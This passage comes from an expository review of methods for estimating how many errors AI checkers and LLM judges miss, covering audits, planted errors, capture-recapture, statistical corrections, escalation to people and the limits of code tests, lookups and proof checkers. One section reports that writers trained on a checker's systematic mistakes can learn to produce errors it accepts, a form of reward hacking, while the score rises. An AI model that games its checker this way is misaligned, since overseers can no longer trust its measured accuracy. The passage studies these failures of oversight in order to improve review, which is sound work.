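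Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested this kind of weighting on multiple-choice questions with known answers. They grouped a model's answers by its stated confidence, labelled a random sample from each group as right or wrong, and estimated the model's overall accuracy. The estimates were almost unbiased, even though stated confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. How they divided the labels among the groups mattered more. With 200 labels for GPT-5.5's answers, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points when larger groups got more labels and 4.6 points when every group got the same number.

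Every item also needs some chance of being sampled. Pinterest is more likely to sample content that many people have seen and that its safety models rate as risky, but it gives everything else a small chance too. Otherwise, the estimate would leave out violations that the safety models miss.

An audit can also go wrong if someone watches the results come in and stops when they look decisive. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) simulated 200 audits and recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every item. The interval contained the true rate every time in only 53.5% of the audits. A wider type of interval, designed for repeated inspection, did so in 99.5%.

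### Planting errors

If researchers plant errors in a text, they know where each one is and don't have to search the claims the checker passed to find the ones it missed. If a checker catches 35 of 50 planted errors, its miss rate on them is 30%. Suppose it also finds 70 natural errors that a person confirms. If it misses natural errors at the same rate, the text contained 100 of them, and the checker missed 30.

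That calculation assumes that natural errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. If the checker caught only half of the natural errors, there were 140 and it missed 70. Planted errors were easier to catch in the tests on circuit designs and database queries described earlier. One likely reason is that researchers usually plant an error by changing a sound text, and other passages may still contradict the change. Natural errors often leave fewer contradictions, and the checker may lack the same knowledge that the writer lacked. But planted errors can be harder to catch than natural ones if researchers keep those that a checker has missed.

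One compromise is to plant errors that people really made. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, describe two experiments that did this with software requirements. The researchers put 15 to 29 defects back into each of four documents. These defects had arisen while the document was being written or had come to light later in development. Professionals then inspected the documents. Planting real errors makes them more realistic than invented ones, but it leaves out any that nobody found.

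Researchers can also plant more errors than they realise. Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, reports making this mistake in an earlier version of a test in which language models audited records of simulated trades against a list of rules. To make some tasks harder, Xue changed the recorded intention behind a trade that already broke one rule. The change broke a second rule, that the record must explain any difference between the intended and approved trades. The answer key still listed only one violation, so the scoring treated a correct report of the second as a false alarm.

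The prompts for these trading tasks also stated that exactly one record had been tampered with. When two rules were broken, the models usually reported one violation and stopped. Correcting the answer key removed the unfair penalty but could not show whether the models had overlooked the other violation or had taken the prompt to mean there was only one.

Xue then built new tasks with no defects, one defect or two. Two separately written rule checks had to agree with the answer key, and the prompt let the model report any number of defects. In five of six combinations of model and task source, the model reported the original defect less often when there was a second one. The median drop was 27 percentage points, although only three of the drops remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. A miss rate measured on texts with one error may therefore be too low for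 texts with several.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the better of the two models at finding both defects, but it also reported problems in 98 of the 100 clean tasks, and only 15% of its findings were correct.

### Telling the checker how many errors to find

Mentioning the number of errors in the prompt distorts some scores much more than others. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 essay passages with three to seven language errors each. Some prompts gave no number, some gave the true number, and others gave a number that was too high or too low by two.

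When the number of errors stated in the prompt was four higher, the four GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors on average, or 82% to 94% of the difference. The two Gemini models reported only about 0.2 more. The Gemini models reported too few errors with either prompt, so their smaller increase doesn't make them better checkers.

In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only "theirselves" when the prompt didn't say how many errors to expect. When told there were six, it reported that error again and added five unsupported complaints, four of them about spaces that weren't there. On another passage with four errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 cut its list of reported errors from 11 to two when the prompt gave a low number.

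Yang then compared two scores, one for reporting the right number of errors and one for making the right corrections. On 83 of the passages, telling the models the true number of errors raised the first score by 0.22 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised the second by only 0.04. The models had mostly copied the number from the prompt. A test of missed errors therefore has to match each report to a specific error, and the prompt shouldn't reveal how many errors there are.

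### Estimating missed errors from overlap

Two checkers' findings can give an estimate of the total number of errors without a search through the passed claims. Suppose checker A finds 60 real errors, checker B finds 50, and 40 of these are the same. B has found two thirds of A's errors. If B also finds two thirds of all errors, its 50 imply a total of 75:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A\,n_B}{n_{AB}} = \frac{60 \times 50}{40} = 75$$

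Together the checkers found 70 different errors, so about five remain. The implied miss rates are 20% for A and 33% for B.

Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the ones they catch, then see how many of those turn up in a second catch. In 1992, Stephen Eick and colleagues brought the method to software inspection by treating each inspector's findings as a separate catch. They applied it to 13 reviews of requirements and designs, but could not immediately check their estimates because nobody knew the true number of defects. The experiments with restored defects provided that check.

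The method assumes that B is no more likely to find an error because A has found it. That assumption fails when the checkers share blind spots. Suppose there are 100 errors, including 25 that neither checker can detect. Of the other 75, A finds 60 and B finds 50, with 40 in common. The counts are the same as before, so the estimate is still 75, but both checkers have missed 30 errors instead of five. A's true miss rate is 40%, twice the estimated 20%.

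Language models share blind spots, as Rao and Callison-Burch found with their judges. Even with unrelated checkers, the estimate would be too low if some errors were much easier to see than others, because both checkers would tend to find the easy ones.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method by estimating how many AI agent actions were missing from every log, in runs where the true count was known. The test used three records: two activity logs that lost entries during the same outages, and the final state of the system, which missed actions that later ones had overwritten or undone. With all three records, the 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 usable runs. With the two activity logs alone, it did in only 10, and the estimate was on average about 54 actions too low, in runs of 316 to 353 actions.

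The failures can be hard to notice. In a simulation, Theodoro made the activity logs 20% more likely to lose the actions that the final state could not show. The share of intervals that contained the true count fell from about 95% to 19%, but the intervals were barely wider. Two language models may resemble the two activity logs. Pairing a model with a person who looks things up, or with a program that searches a database, makes independence more plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

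Other mistakes push the estimate up. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) sets out the counts the method needs: defects found only by the first inspector, only by the second, and by both. Someone therefore has to recognise when two differently worded reports describe the same error. If that person recognises only 30 of the 40 matches in the example, the estimate rises from 75 to 100. False alarms would also raise it to 100 if A's list contained an extra 20 reports that were false and that B didn't share.

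Takamatsu and colleagues measured this effect on a large computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They used text searches to count how often its files used definitions from other files, and compared the results with a complete index. When 82% of a search's matches were genuine, the overlap estimate was 1.22 times the true number. When one of the two lists is complete, the ratio must be 1/0.82, or about 1.22.

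The pattern of agreement among three checkers is enough to estimate each one's error rates without reference labels, provided that their mistakes are independent. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, the average error of the estimated success rate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the checkers' mistakes became more closely related. When people checked a random 10% of the items, the error stayed below one point. Theodoro also cites an attempt to estimate the number of wrong labels from the overlap between language-model judges, in which the intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a plain count.

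### Correcting the flag rate

Once an audit has established a checker's error rates, the operator can use them to estimate how many errors a new batch contains from the share it flags. With base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f*, the flag rate *p* combines caught errors and false alarms, and solving for *b* gives the correction:

$$p = b(1-m) + (1-b)f \quad\Rightarrow\quad b = \frac{p-f}{1-m-f}$$

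The checker in the audit flagged 15% of the claims, so the formula gives (0.15 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.40 − 0.10), or 10%. Statisticians call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The denominator is the difference between how often the checker flags wrong claims and how often it flags correct ones, here 60% minus 10%. Dividing by it magnifies any mistake in the other numbers. If the audit had found a false alarm rate of 12% instead of 10%, the same flag rate would imply that only about 6% of claims are wrong.

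Choi and colleagues give an approximation for the variance of the corrected estimate. With *M* claims judged by the checker, and error rates measured on *n*<sub>w</sub> wrong and *n*<sub>c</sub> correct claims labelled by people, it is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat b) \approx \frac{1}{(1-m-f)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{M} + \frac{b^2 m(1-m)}{n_w} + \frac{(1-b)^2 f(1-f)}{n_c}\right]$$

Running the checker on more claims shrinks only the first term, because the other two depend on human labels. A weak checker makes all three terms larger.

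*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this correction with newer methods, including prediction-powered inference (PPI). PPI measures the difference between the checker's flag rate and the true error rate on the labelled claims, then subtracts it from the flag rate on the rest. It doesn't estimate the miss and false alarm rates separately. If the checker flags 75 of 500 labelled claims and people find that 50 are wrong, it overcounts by 5 percentage points, so a 15% flag rate on the remaining claims becomes an estimated error rate of 10%.

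A variant called PPI++ also adjusts the weight given to the checker's verdicts. When the verdicts carry little information, their weight is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. With the best weight, PPI++ is as precise as any method can be for yes-or-no labels without further assumptions.

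The table shows approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for the three methods. In this example, 10% of claims are wrong, people have labelled 500 random claims, and the checker has judged another 10,000. The 500 human labels alone would give a margin of ±2.6.

| Miss rate | False alarm rate | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | ±1.8 | ±1.6 | ±1.5 |
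| 40% | 10% | ±5.9 | ±3.2 | ±2.4 |
| 70% | 20% | ±36 | ±4.3 | ±2.6 |

For the middle checker, the old correction is much less precise than ignoring the checker and using only the human labels. PPI++ avoids that loss but adds very little precision. Using the checker improves precision substantially only in the first row, where the checker is very good. With few labels, the best weight is uncertain, so the real gain may be smaller.

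Another approach, used in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), combines a few human labels with many verdicts from a judge and assumes upper and lower limits on the judge's error rates. This can help when there is good reason to trust the limits, but wrong limits can bias the result.

When errors are rare, the false alarm rate matters most. Dobi and colleagues consider a case where 0.1% of content breaks the rules. If the labeling model wrongly flags 0.1% of the acceptable content, about half of its flags are false, and the measured rate is nearly twice the true one. Missing a tenth of the violations would lower the measured rate by only a tenth. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and, as a rule of thumb, corrects it when the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

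### How many human labels a checker can save

The small gain from PPI++ in the middle row reflects a general limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, studied methods that correct a judge's verdicts with a small set of trusted labels to give an unbiased estimate. They proved that, however many verdicts the judge provides, it can multiply the effective number of labels by at most

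$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. For the middle checker, ρ² is about 0.18, so 500 labels plus any number of verdicts are worth at most about 610 labels. For the strong checker, the limit is about 1,800.

The paper's main result is that ρ² is at most one half when a judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the answers it judges. Such a judge can at best halve the number of labels needed. This limit applies to the middle checker, because 87% of its verdicts are correct, compared with 90% of the claims.

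This condition holds exactly when at most half of the judge's flags are real. The best guess about a flagged answer is then still that it is correct, so the flag removes relatively little uncertainty. As earlier examples showed, this is common when the writer is good. The limit doesn't apply when checking is so much easier than writing that most flags are real.

In tests on multiple-choice questions and conversations, Dorner and colleagues found that AI judges saved more than half of the human labels only when leading models judged much weaker ones. Choi and colleagues compared the Rogan–Gladen correction with having people check randomly chosen answers, using 56 pairs of models on text questions and 56 on questions with images. Even under ideal conditions, the judge saved labels in only six of the text pairs and none of the image pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly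 84% of the time, yet using it would have required four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. PPI++ would avoid most of that extra labelling, but the limit still applies to it.

A judge that is usually right can still produce a large bias in a model's measured accuracy. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that is right 84% of the time could overstate or understate a model's accuracy by up to 16 points, with the largest error when all its mistakes go in one direction. When Llama-3-70B, which answered 79% of the questions correctly, supplied the answer key for ten leading models, their ranking changed substantially.

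### When the writer changes

The correction also assumes that the checker's error rates haven't changed since they were measured. Suppose an operator measures a 40% miss rate and a 10% false alarm rate, then replaces the writer. The new writer gets 10% of its claims wrong, as the old one did, but its errors are subtler and the checker misses 60% of them. The checker now flags 13% of claims instead of 15%. Using the old rates, the correction estimates that only 6% of claims are wrong, so the operator believes the error rate has fallen when it is still 10%.

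Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured how much this matters for AI agents that write software. Three judges, GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, reviewed fixes for the same 250 reported problems by 35 versions of a coding agent. The versions used the same agent program but varied in underlying model and settings. The judges saw only the problem and the proposed fix. Li counted a fix as correct if it passed the software's tests.

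GPT-6 Sol's miss rate ranged from 2% to 69%, depending on which version of the coding agent wrote the fix, and the other two judges had even wider ranges. All three judges missed a larger share of the errors made by more capable versions, even when Li compared faulty fixes for the same problem. Their miss rates were 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the more capable half of the versions than for the less capable half. Li found the same pattern with eight versions of another coding agent, but neither result shows that greater capability caused the higher miss rates.

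Li then compared 20 pairs of older and newer versions. Without correction, the judges' estimate of the difference in success rates was off by 3.8 points on average. When Li corrected the newer version's result with error rates measured on the older one, the average error rose to 19.5 points. The correction made the comparison worse in 59 of 60 cases, partly because these judges were only slightly more likely to accept a good fix than a bad one, so the correction divided by a small number.

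Ameur and colleagues derived the size of this bias. If *m*₀ and *f*₀ are the old rates and *m* and *f* the current ones, then in large samples

$$\text{corrected rate} - \text{true rate} = \frac{b(m_0-m) + (1-b)(f-f_0)}{1-m_0-f_0}$$

For the new writer in the example, this is 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.6)/0.5, or −4 points, the difference between 6% and 10%. The researchers also simulated four agents whose work differed in ways that affected the judge. Even with perfectly measured average error rates, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 1.6% of the time, and none of the 250 runs ranked the agents correctly. With random human checks of each agent's own work, the intervals contained the true rate between 93.9% and 95.0% of the time.

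Some operators rerun the checker on a fixed set of labelled texts to watch for changes. This can reveal that the checker has changed. It can't reveal that the checker misses more errors because the writer has changed, since the texts stay the same. To detect that, operators have to label the new writer's output. The checker adds little to those labels when comparing two versions. With 80 labelled problems, Li's intervals were about 15 points wide without a checker and only 5% narrower with one.

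### Errors in the reference labels

All of these methods ultimately rely on someone's judgment of what is wrong, and that judgment can be mistaken. In one collection of web tasks that Li used, two experts judged the same 84 attempts and agreed 89.3% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded.

Tests can be wrong too. Li had GPT-5.5 review a sample of the fixes with access to the developers' own solution and the tests. Its verdict differed from the test result for 23% of the fixes that failed the tests but were accepted by most judges, and for 49% of the fixes that passed but were rejected by most judges. When the tests and all three judges agreed, its verdict differed only 3% of the time. Some tests may have required details that weren't in the problem report. GPT-5.5's verdicts suggest that some apparent misses were good fixes, but they aren't a better answer key than the tests, since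 GPT-5.5 may share the judges' mistakes.

A few wrong labels can change a measured miss rate considerably. Suppose a checker with a 40% miss rate and a 10% false alarm rate reviews 1,000 claims, 100 of which are wrong. If the reference labels mark 2% of the correct claims as errors, the checker will rightly pass about 16 of those 18 claims, but they will count as misses and raise its measured miss rate to about 48%. If only 20 of the 1,000 claims are wrong, the same 2% labelling error rate raises the measured miss rate to about 65%.

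When a language model supplies the labels, the measured miss rate can be too low. Suppose a checker catches 60 of 100 errors and misses 40, but the labelling model also marks 30 of those 40 as correct. The test would record 10 misses among 70 errors, a miss rate of 14% instead of 40%. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested judges partly on 54 samples of code quality. Human experts had scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts had labelled the other 39. High agreement with such labels could partly reflect mistakes that the judge and the labelling model share.

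A label may also measure something other than what the checker was told to assess. In Li's study, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled simulated requests to a shop, and the reference label depended only on whether the final database was correct. By this label, GPT-4o's success rate was 9 points lower than Claude's, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, rated it 17.8 points higher. In about a third of the successful Claude conversations that it rejected, the judge cited a rule against replying to the customer and using a tool in the same turn. Claude often did both, and the reference label ignored that rule. Counting these rejections simply as the judge's mistakes would hide the fact that the judge and the label used different criteria for a correct conversation.

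## How to design review around a checker that misses errors

Newer models and better prompts lower a checker's miss rate, but some errors still get through, and the rest of the review has to catch them.

### Sending each claim to a check that could expose its error

A checker that reads the whole battery report judges the invented article and the wrong sum in the same way, although different evidence would expose each error. A reviewer can instead split the text into claims and choose a check for each. Factual claims can be looked up, and calculations and programs can be run on a computer. A mathematical argument can be written in a formal language and given to a proof checker, which accepts it only if every step follows from fixed rules.

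*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, ReasonDiag, which checks the step-by-step reasoning that models write before they answer. A language model splits the reasoning into sentences, marks those that contain a checkable claim and lists the earlier sentences that each one relies on. A search tool gathers evidence for and against the factual claims. To check the logic, the model translates a sentence and its premises into formulas, and a program called Z3 tests whether the sentence follows from the premises. On 13 pieces of reasoning with 1,171 checkable sentences, ReasonDiag caught 80% of the wrong sentences on average, while GPT-5 with a simple yes-or-no prompt caught 66%.

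ReasonDiag raised more false alarms than GPT-5 alone. On average, only 31% of its flags were correct, compared with 43% for GPT-5. The researchers chose to favour catching errors over avoiding false alarms, so ReasonDiag flags a fact when sources conflict or the search finds nothing, and it flags any logical step that leaves an assumption unstated. It also uses a language model to route sentences, and any sentence the model wrongly marks as uncheckable is not checked.

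Looking up every claim is slow and expensive, so some systems first have the model answer from memory. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B answers a question and rates its confidence in the answer. If the rating is high enough, the system returns the answer without searching. Otherwise it searches trusted sources on the subject, then the open web, and declines to answer if neither supports an answer. Because the first step is a self-check, errors the model is confident about are never looked up. An operator can avoid this by choosing which claims to look up by type, such as names, dates, figures and references, but this means looking up many claims that were already right.

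### Three verdicts instead of two

When a closed-book checker passes a citation of an invented article, it may have mistaken the article for a real one, or it may have found no evidence against it. A pass/fail record doesn't distinguish between these cases. The operator can instead record one of three verdicts: "supported" if the check found evidence for the claim, "contradicted" if it found evidence against it, and "not checkable here" if it could not settle the matter.

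Suppose a review of a 20-claim report finds support for 12 claims, contradicts one and cannot settle seven. If the only verdicts were pass and fail, the unsettled claims would count as passes and the reader would see 19. With a third verdict for unsettled claims, the reader can see which seven nobody has confirmed. ReasonDiag treats missing evidence as an error, and some of the 16 people who tried it asked for separate labels for missing and contradicting evidence.

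A checker's verdict should depend on evidence that a program or a person can inspect, because allowing the checker to answer "cannot decide" is not enough. In *DATUM*, Wang (2026) gave language-model judges that option when they checked answers to geography questions. Single judges running on three large models still gave a verdict in at least 95% of cases, and many of those verdicts were wrong. A checker might, for example, have to supply the passage, record or calculation behind each "supported" verdict, and a program could confirm that the quoted words appear in the source. Under this rule, a closed-book checker could confirm a sum or a match between two passages, but it could not mark a citation as supported from memory.

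A checker that can answer "uncertain" may leave too many claims unsettled to be useful. In the tests on references, a prompt that invited uncertainty led some models to call nearly everything uncertain. Because a checker can lower its miss rate by giving no verdict on the hard claims, an operator should track the share of claims without a verdict alongside the miss rate.

### A formal checker compared with language-model judges

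Wang's system, DATUM, limits the language model to translating a question and an answer's reasoning into precise statements, such as the distance between two listed places. A program called the kernel then recomputes each value from map data and applies fixed rules, without using a language model. If DATUM knows of several meanings for the wording, the kernel checks each one.

One question was which direction the Little Mermaid statue lies from Copenhagen Central Station, with only north, south, east and west as options. The statue's compass bearing is 44.0 degrees, just inside the northern sector, so "North" is correct, but "East" is correct if the larger difference in raw coordinates decides. DATUM reported that the answer depended on how direction was defined. The language-model judges gave conflicting verdicts on "North", and none flagged the ambiguity.

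The main test used 585 answers by GPT-4o, of which 158 were wrong. DATUM and the judges ran on GPT-6 Sol. A generic judge checked only whether the conclusion was correct, while an informed judge also looked for DATUM's types of error. A step-level judge labelled every sentence before judging the conclusion. GPT-4o then used the feedback to revise rejected answers, and the same checker reviewed the revisions.

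| Checker | Wrong answers passed at first check | Added after repair and recheck | Total passed | Wrong answers repaired, of 124 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DATUM | 4 | 2 | 6 | 103 |
| Step-level judge | 27 | 19 | 46 | 83 |
| Informed judge | 33 | 24 | 57 | 84 |
| Generic judge | 55 | 22 | 77 | 72 |

Among the answers that passed the first check, 1.1% were wrong with DATUM and 13.5% with the generic judge. Wang calls this figure "false negatives", but it is the residual error rate. DATUM's rate was lower partly because it gave no verdict on 13% of the answers, including about 30 of the 158 wrong ones, judging by the published figures. When other models did the translation, it left up to 39% undecided. Running DATUM on the whole set cost $11.24, compared with $2.41 for the generic judge.

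The test favoured DATUM in some ways. DATUM handles only seven kinds of spatial question, its kernel could consult geographic databases, and the judges ran without extended reasoning. Turning on extended reasoning lowered the generic judge's residual error rate to 10.1%, but the step-level judge's rate stayed at 7.5% and DATUM's at 1.1%, so the lack of extended reasoning explains only a little of the difference.

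Wang also planted one faulty step in each of 283 answers whose conclusions were right. DATUM located 90% of the faults and the step-level judge 81%, but the judge also rejected 24% of the conclusions, while DATUM rejected none. DATUM recomputes the conclusion separately, so a faulty step does not lead it to reject a correct answer.

### How repeated checking lets errors through

Repair added wrong answers for every checker in the table, because a revision that is still wrong gets a new chance to pass. Let *m* be the miss rate and *r* the share of caught errors that a revision fixes. Suppose the operator repeats the cycle until every answer passes, and the checker misses the same share of errors each time. The share *P* of the original errors that eventually pass uncorrected is then

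$$P = m + (1-m)(1-r)P \quad\Rightarrow\quad P = \frac{m}{m+r-mr}$$

If a checker misses 40% of errors and revisions fix half of those it catches, repeating the check until the text passes lets through 57% of the errors, compared with 40% after a single check. If revisions fixed nothing, every error would eventually pass. A checker that gives consistent verdicts lets through fewer errors than this calculation suggests, because it keeps rejecting the same error. But a revision may replace an obvious error with a subtler one, or spoil a correct answer that the checker wrongly flagged.

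In Wang's test, one round of repair raised the number of wrong answers the generic judge passed from 55 to 77. Many correct revisions also passed, so the share of passed answers that were wrong may not have risen. But if a competent person had handled the rejected answers instead, most of the 22 additional errors would probably not have reached the reader.

The quality of the feedback also matters. DATUM's reports identify the first faulty step and suggest a fix, and they led to more repairs than any judge's comments did. The repair test may have favored DATUM, though, because it used 124 wrong answers, the same number that DATUM had correctly rejected.

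The operator can allow one round of repair and send anything the checker rejects again to a person. In Wang's test, DATUM rejected 133 answers at first and 33 after repair, so a person would have reviewed only the 33. The operator can also make acceptance harder, as Huang and Yang did when they required five passes in a row, but this rejects more correct answers.

### Auditing a sample of what passes

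Before release, a person should also check a random sample of the passed claims. If a share *q* of the passed claims is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no errors is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If the residual error rate *q* is 1%, a random sample of *n* = 300 passed claims has a 4.9% chance of containing no errors. So if a person checks 300 random passed claims and finds no errors, the operator can be 95% confident that the residual error rate is below about 1%. When a sample contains no errors, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n*.

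| Upper limit on residual error rate (95% confidence) | Sample needed if it contains no errors | Sample needed if it contains one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |

The operator has to choose the sample size before seeing the results. A strict test also holds back some good batches. If the true residual error rate is 0.5%, half the permitted level, a sample of 300 will contain at least one error 78% of the time. One error in 300 raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%, but it doesn't show that the batch is unacceptable.

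The calculation also assumes that the sampled claims are independent, but claims from the same report often share a source or a misunderstanding. Suppose the 300 claims come from 15 reports, 20 from each, and errors in the same report have a correlation of 0.25. If we apply the formula for the effective number of checkers to these claims, the sample carries about as much information as 52 independent claims, and the upper limit rises from about 1% to about 6%. Taking one claim from each of 300 reports avoids most of this problem.

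How low the residual error rate must be depends on what an error costs. Each passed item saves one human review, but it carries an expected loss equal to the residual error rate times the cost of an error. If people would catch every error and the checker costs almost nothing to run, relying on its passes is cheaper than reviewing everything only when

$$\frac{\text{cost of a missed error}}{\text{cost of one review}} < \frac{1}{\text{residual error rate}}$$

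A checker with a residual error rate of 1% is worth using only if a missed error costs less than 100 reviews. For the checker in the first section, which has a rate of 4.7%, the limit is about 21 reviews. Wang estimated the limit at 23 to 93 reviews for DATUM, depending on the model, and 10 to 19 for the language-model methods. When Wang assumed that a review cost $100 and a missed error $10,000, having people review everything was cheaper than using any of the checkers.

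### Passing uncertain cases to people

An operator can also have people review the cases that the checker is least sure about. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) worked out in *Trust or Escalate* what such a system can guarantee. Their judges are AI models that predict which of two AI-written answers people would prefer. A cheap model judges first, and a stronger one takes over if the first model's confidence is below a threshold. If the strongest model is also unsure, the system gives no verdict.

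To measure confidence, the researchers show a model examples of different annotators' choices and see how far the resulting verdicts agree. They set the threshold with several hundred pairs that people have labelled. Starting with a very strict threshold, they lower it until the upper confidence limit on disagreement with people would exceed the permitted level, α. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of labelled pairs, the result satisfies

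$$\Pr(\text{verdict agrees with people} \mid \text{the system gives a verdict}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The system judged 55.7% of pairs of summaries with a target of 90% agreement, and 63.2% of pairs of chatbot answers with a target of 85%. The researchers set δ to 10%, and the targets held in about 91% of 1,000 random splits of each dataset. Treating GPT-4's confidence as accurate met the targets in only 42% of the splits for summaries and 0.1% for chatbot answers.

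The proof assumes the labelled examples and new cases come from the same distribution. The guarantee still held when Jung and colleagues tested it on answers from models absent from the labelled set. However, *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites recent work in which similar guarantees failed after the data changed, unless researchers verified them again. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) recommends monitoring the thresholds and recalibrating when they drift. It leaves open how people should review the cases without a verdict.

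Even when its assumptions hold, the guarantee concerns agreement with most people, who may be wrong about a fact. It also limits the error rate across all verdicts, not the rate of missed errors. If 5% of claims are wrong, a checker that confidently passes everything satisfies a 10% error limit while missing every error. A separate 10% limit on errors among passed claims would not help, because only 5% of those claims are wrong. The guarantee is evidence that the checker is useful only if the permitted error rate is well below the share of claims that are wrong.

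*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applied the same idea to factual answers. The judge first gives a verdict without searching, searches the web if unsure, and abstains if still unsure. With a 20% limit on wrong verdicts, Qwen3-8B could judge only 7% of its own answers to one set of questions without searching, but 82% when it could search. With a 5% limit, it could judge almost none of them even with search. The paper's proof covers thresholds fixed in advance, but the main experiments chose the best pair of thresholds using the labelled data. The observed error rate still stayed within the limit in every configuration.

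Dependence between cases can also weaken these guarantees. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, studied judges that decide whether AI agents have completed tasks. Several agents attempt each task, and they tend to succeed or fail together. With a 20% error limit, the standard method let the judge decide 98% of the attempts on one collection of web tasks. When the researchers resampled whole tasks, the error rate exceeded that limit in 17.5% of the samples, not the promised 5%. Their own method calculates the risk by resampling tasks.

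Gan and colleagues certified rejections and releases separately, and could rarely certify releases. Agents had failed at 52% to 84% of the attempts in these collections, so releases were harder to certify than they would be for a better writer. The guarantee mostly saved people from reading failed attempts, but they still had to review the work that might be released. The system certified nothing on one collection of code repairs, because hidden tests determined success and the judge could barely tell good repairs from bad ones.

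If the checker escalates only the cases it is unsure about, no person will see the errors it passes with confidence. The operator can catch some of these by also having people review a random sample of the confident passes.

### When the verdicts train the writer

Developers also use checkers' verdicts to train writers. The writer produces several answers to each problem, and the checker scores each answer 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it rejects it. Training then makes the writer more likely to produce the answers that scored above the average for that problem.

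Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies of what happens when some of those scores are wrong. With miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f*, a correct answer scores 1 − *f* on average and a wrong one scores *m*. The writer learns from the difference:

$$\text{learning signal} = (1-f)-m = 1-m-f$$

A checker that misses 40% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers gives the writer half the training signal of a perfect checker, because the gap between the two flag rates is 50 percentage points (60% minus 10%) instead of 100. If the checker flagged wrong and correct answers equally often, the writer would learn nothing, and if it flagged correct answers more often, the writer would learn to prefer wrong ones.

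This formula assumes that the checker's mistakes are random, and random mistakes mostly slow learning. In one study, researchers reversed the scores for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when the scores were correct. The formula predicts only slower learning, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the scores were reversed. With a fixed training budget, slower learning can also reduce final accuracy.

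Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because they depend on features of the answer that the writer can learn to reproduce. If a checker regularly accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, training can produce more of that kind, so that real accuracy stalls or collapses while the score rises. Using a writer's own answers as the reference carries a similar risk. In one run that used the writer's most common answer to each problem as the answer key, the share of scores that were correct fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 training steps, while the average score kept rising.

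Some outside evidence can prevent a collapse. In another study, correct labels for 20% of the problems were enough when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. The research is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a writer used a Qwen model and most of the tasks were math.

A checker may catch fewer errors as the writer trains on its verdicts. An operator should therefore keep at least one check out of training and have people label a fresh sample of the trained writer's output. This requires a second check and more human work.

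### Where outside checkers fail

Tests of code cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test, so incorrect code can pass them. When researchers ran 80 times as many tests on HumanEval, a common set of programming problems, measured success rates fell by as much as 29%. Tests written by a language model can also reject correct code. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 62% of such tests were defective and rejected a known correct repair.

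Rules that compare an answer with a key rarely accept wrong mathematical answers, but they often reject correct ones written in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" where the key has "1/2". In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same rewritten answers, although all those answers were mathematically identical to the key.

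A proof checker such as Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original question. Wang mentions a Paul Erdős problem where a proof checker confirmed a statement that differed from the intended one. Automatic translation carries the same risk. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translated answers into formal statements before proving them, and only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct. Someone who understands the problem should therefore read the formal statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof. DATUM has a similar weakness because it misses any ambiguity that is not on its list.

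Lookups can fail even when they find a relevant source. In a test by Haque and colleagues, one question contained the false premise that Lionel Messi had won a second World Cup. The system found his 2022 win but still confirmed the premise. In other cases it used figures from the wrong year or misread tables. The model was small, and a larger one would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

The table matches the main kinds of error to a check and lists the risk that remains.

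| Kind of error | Check | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
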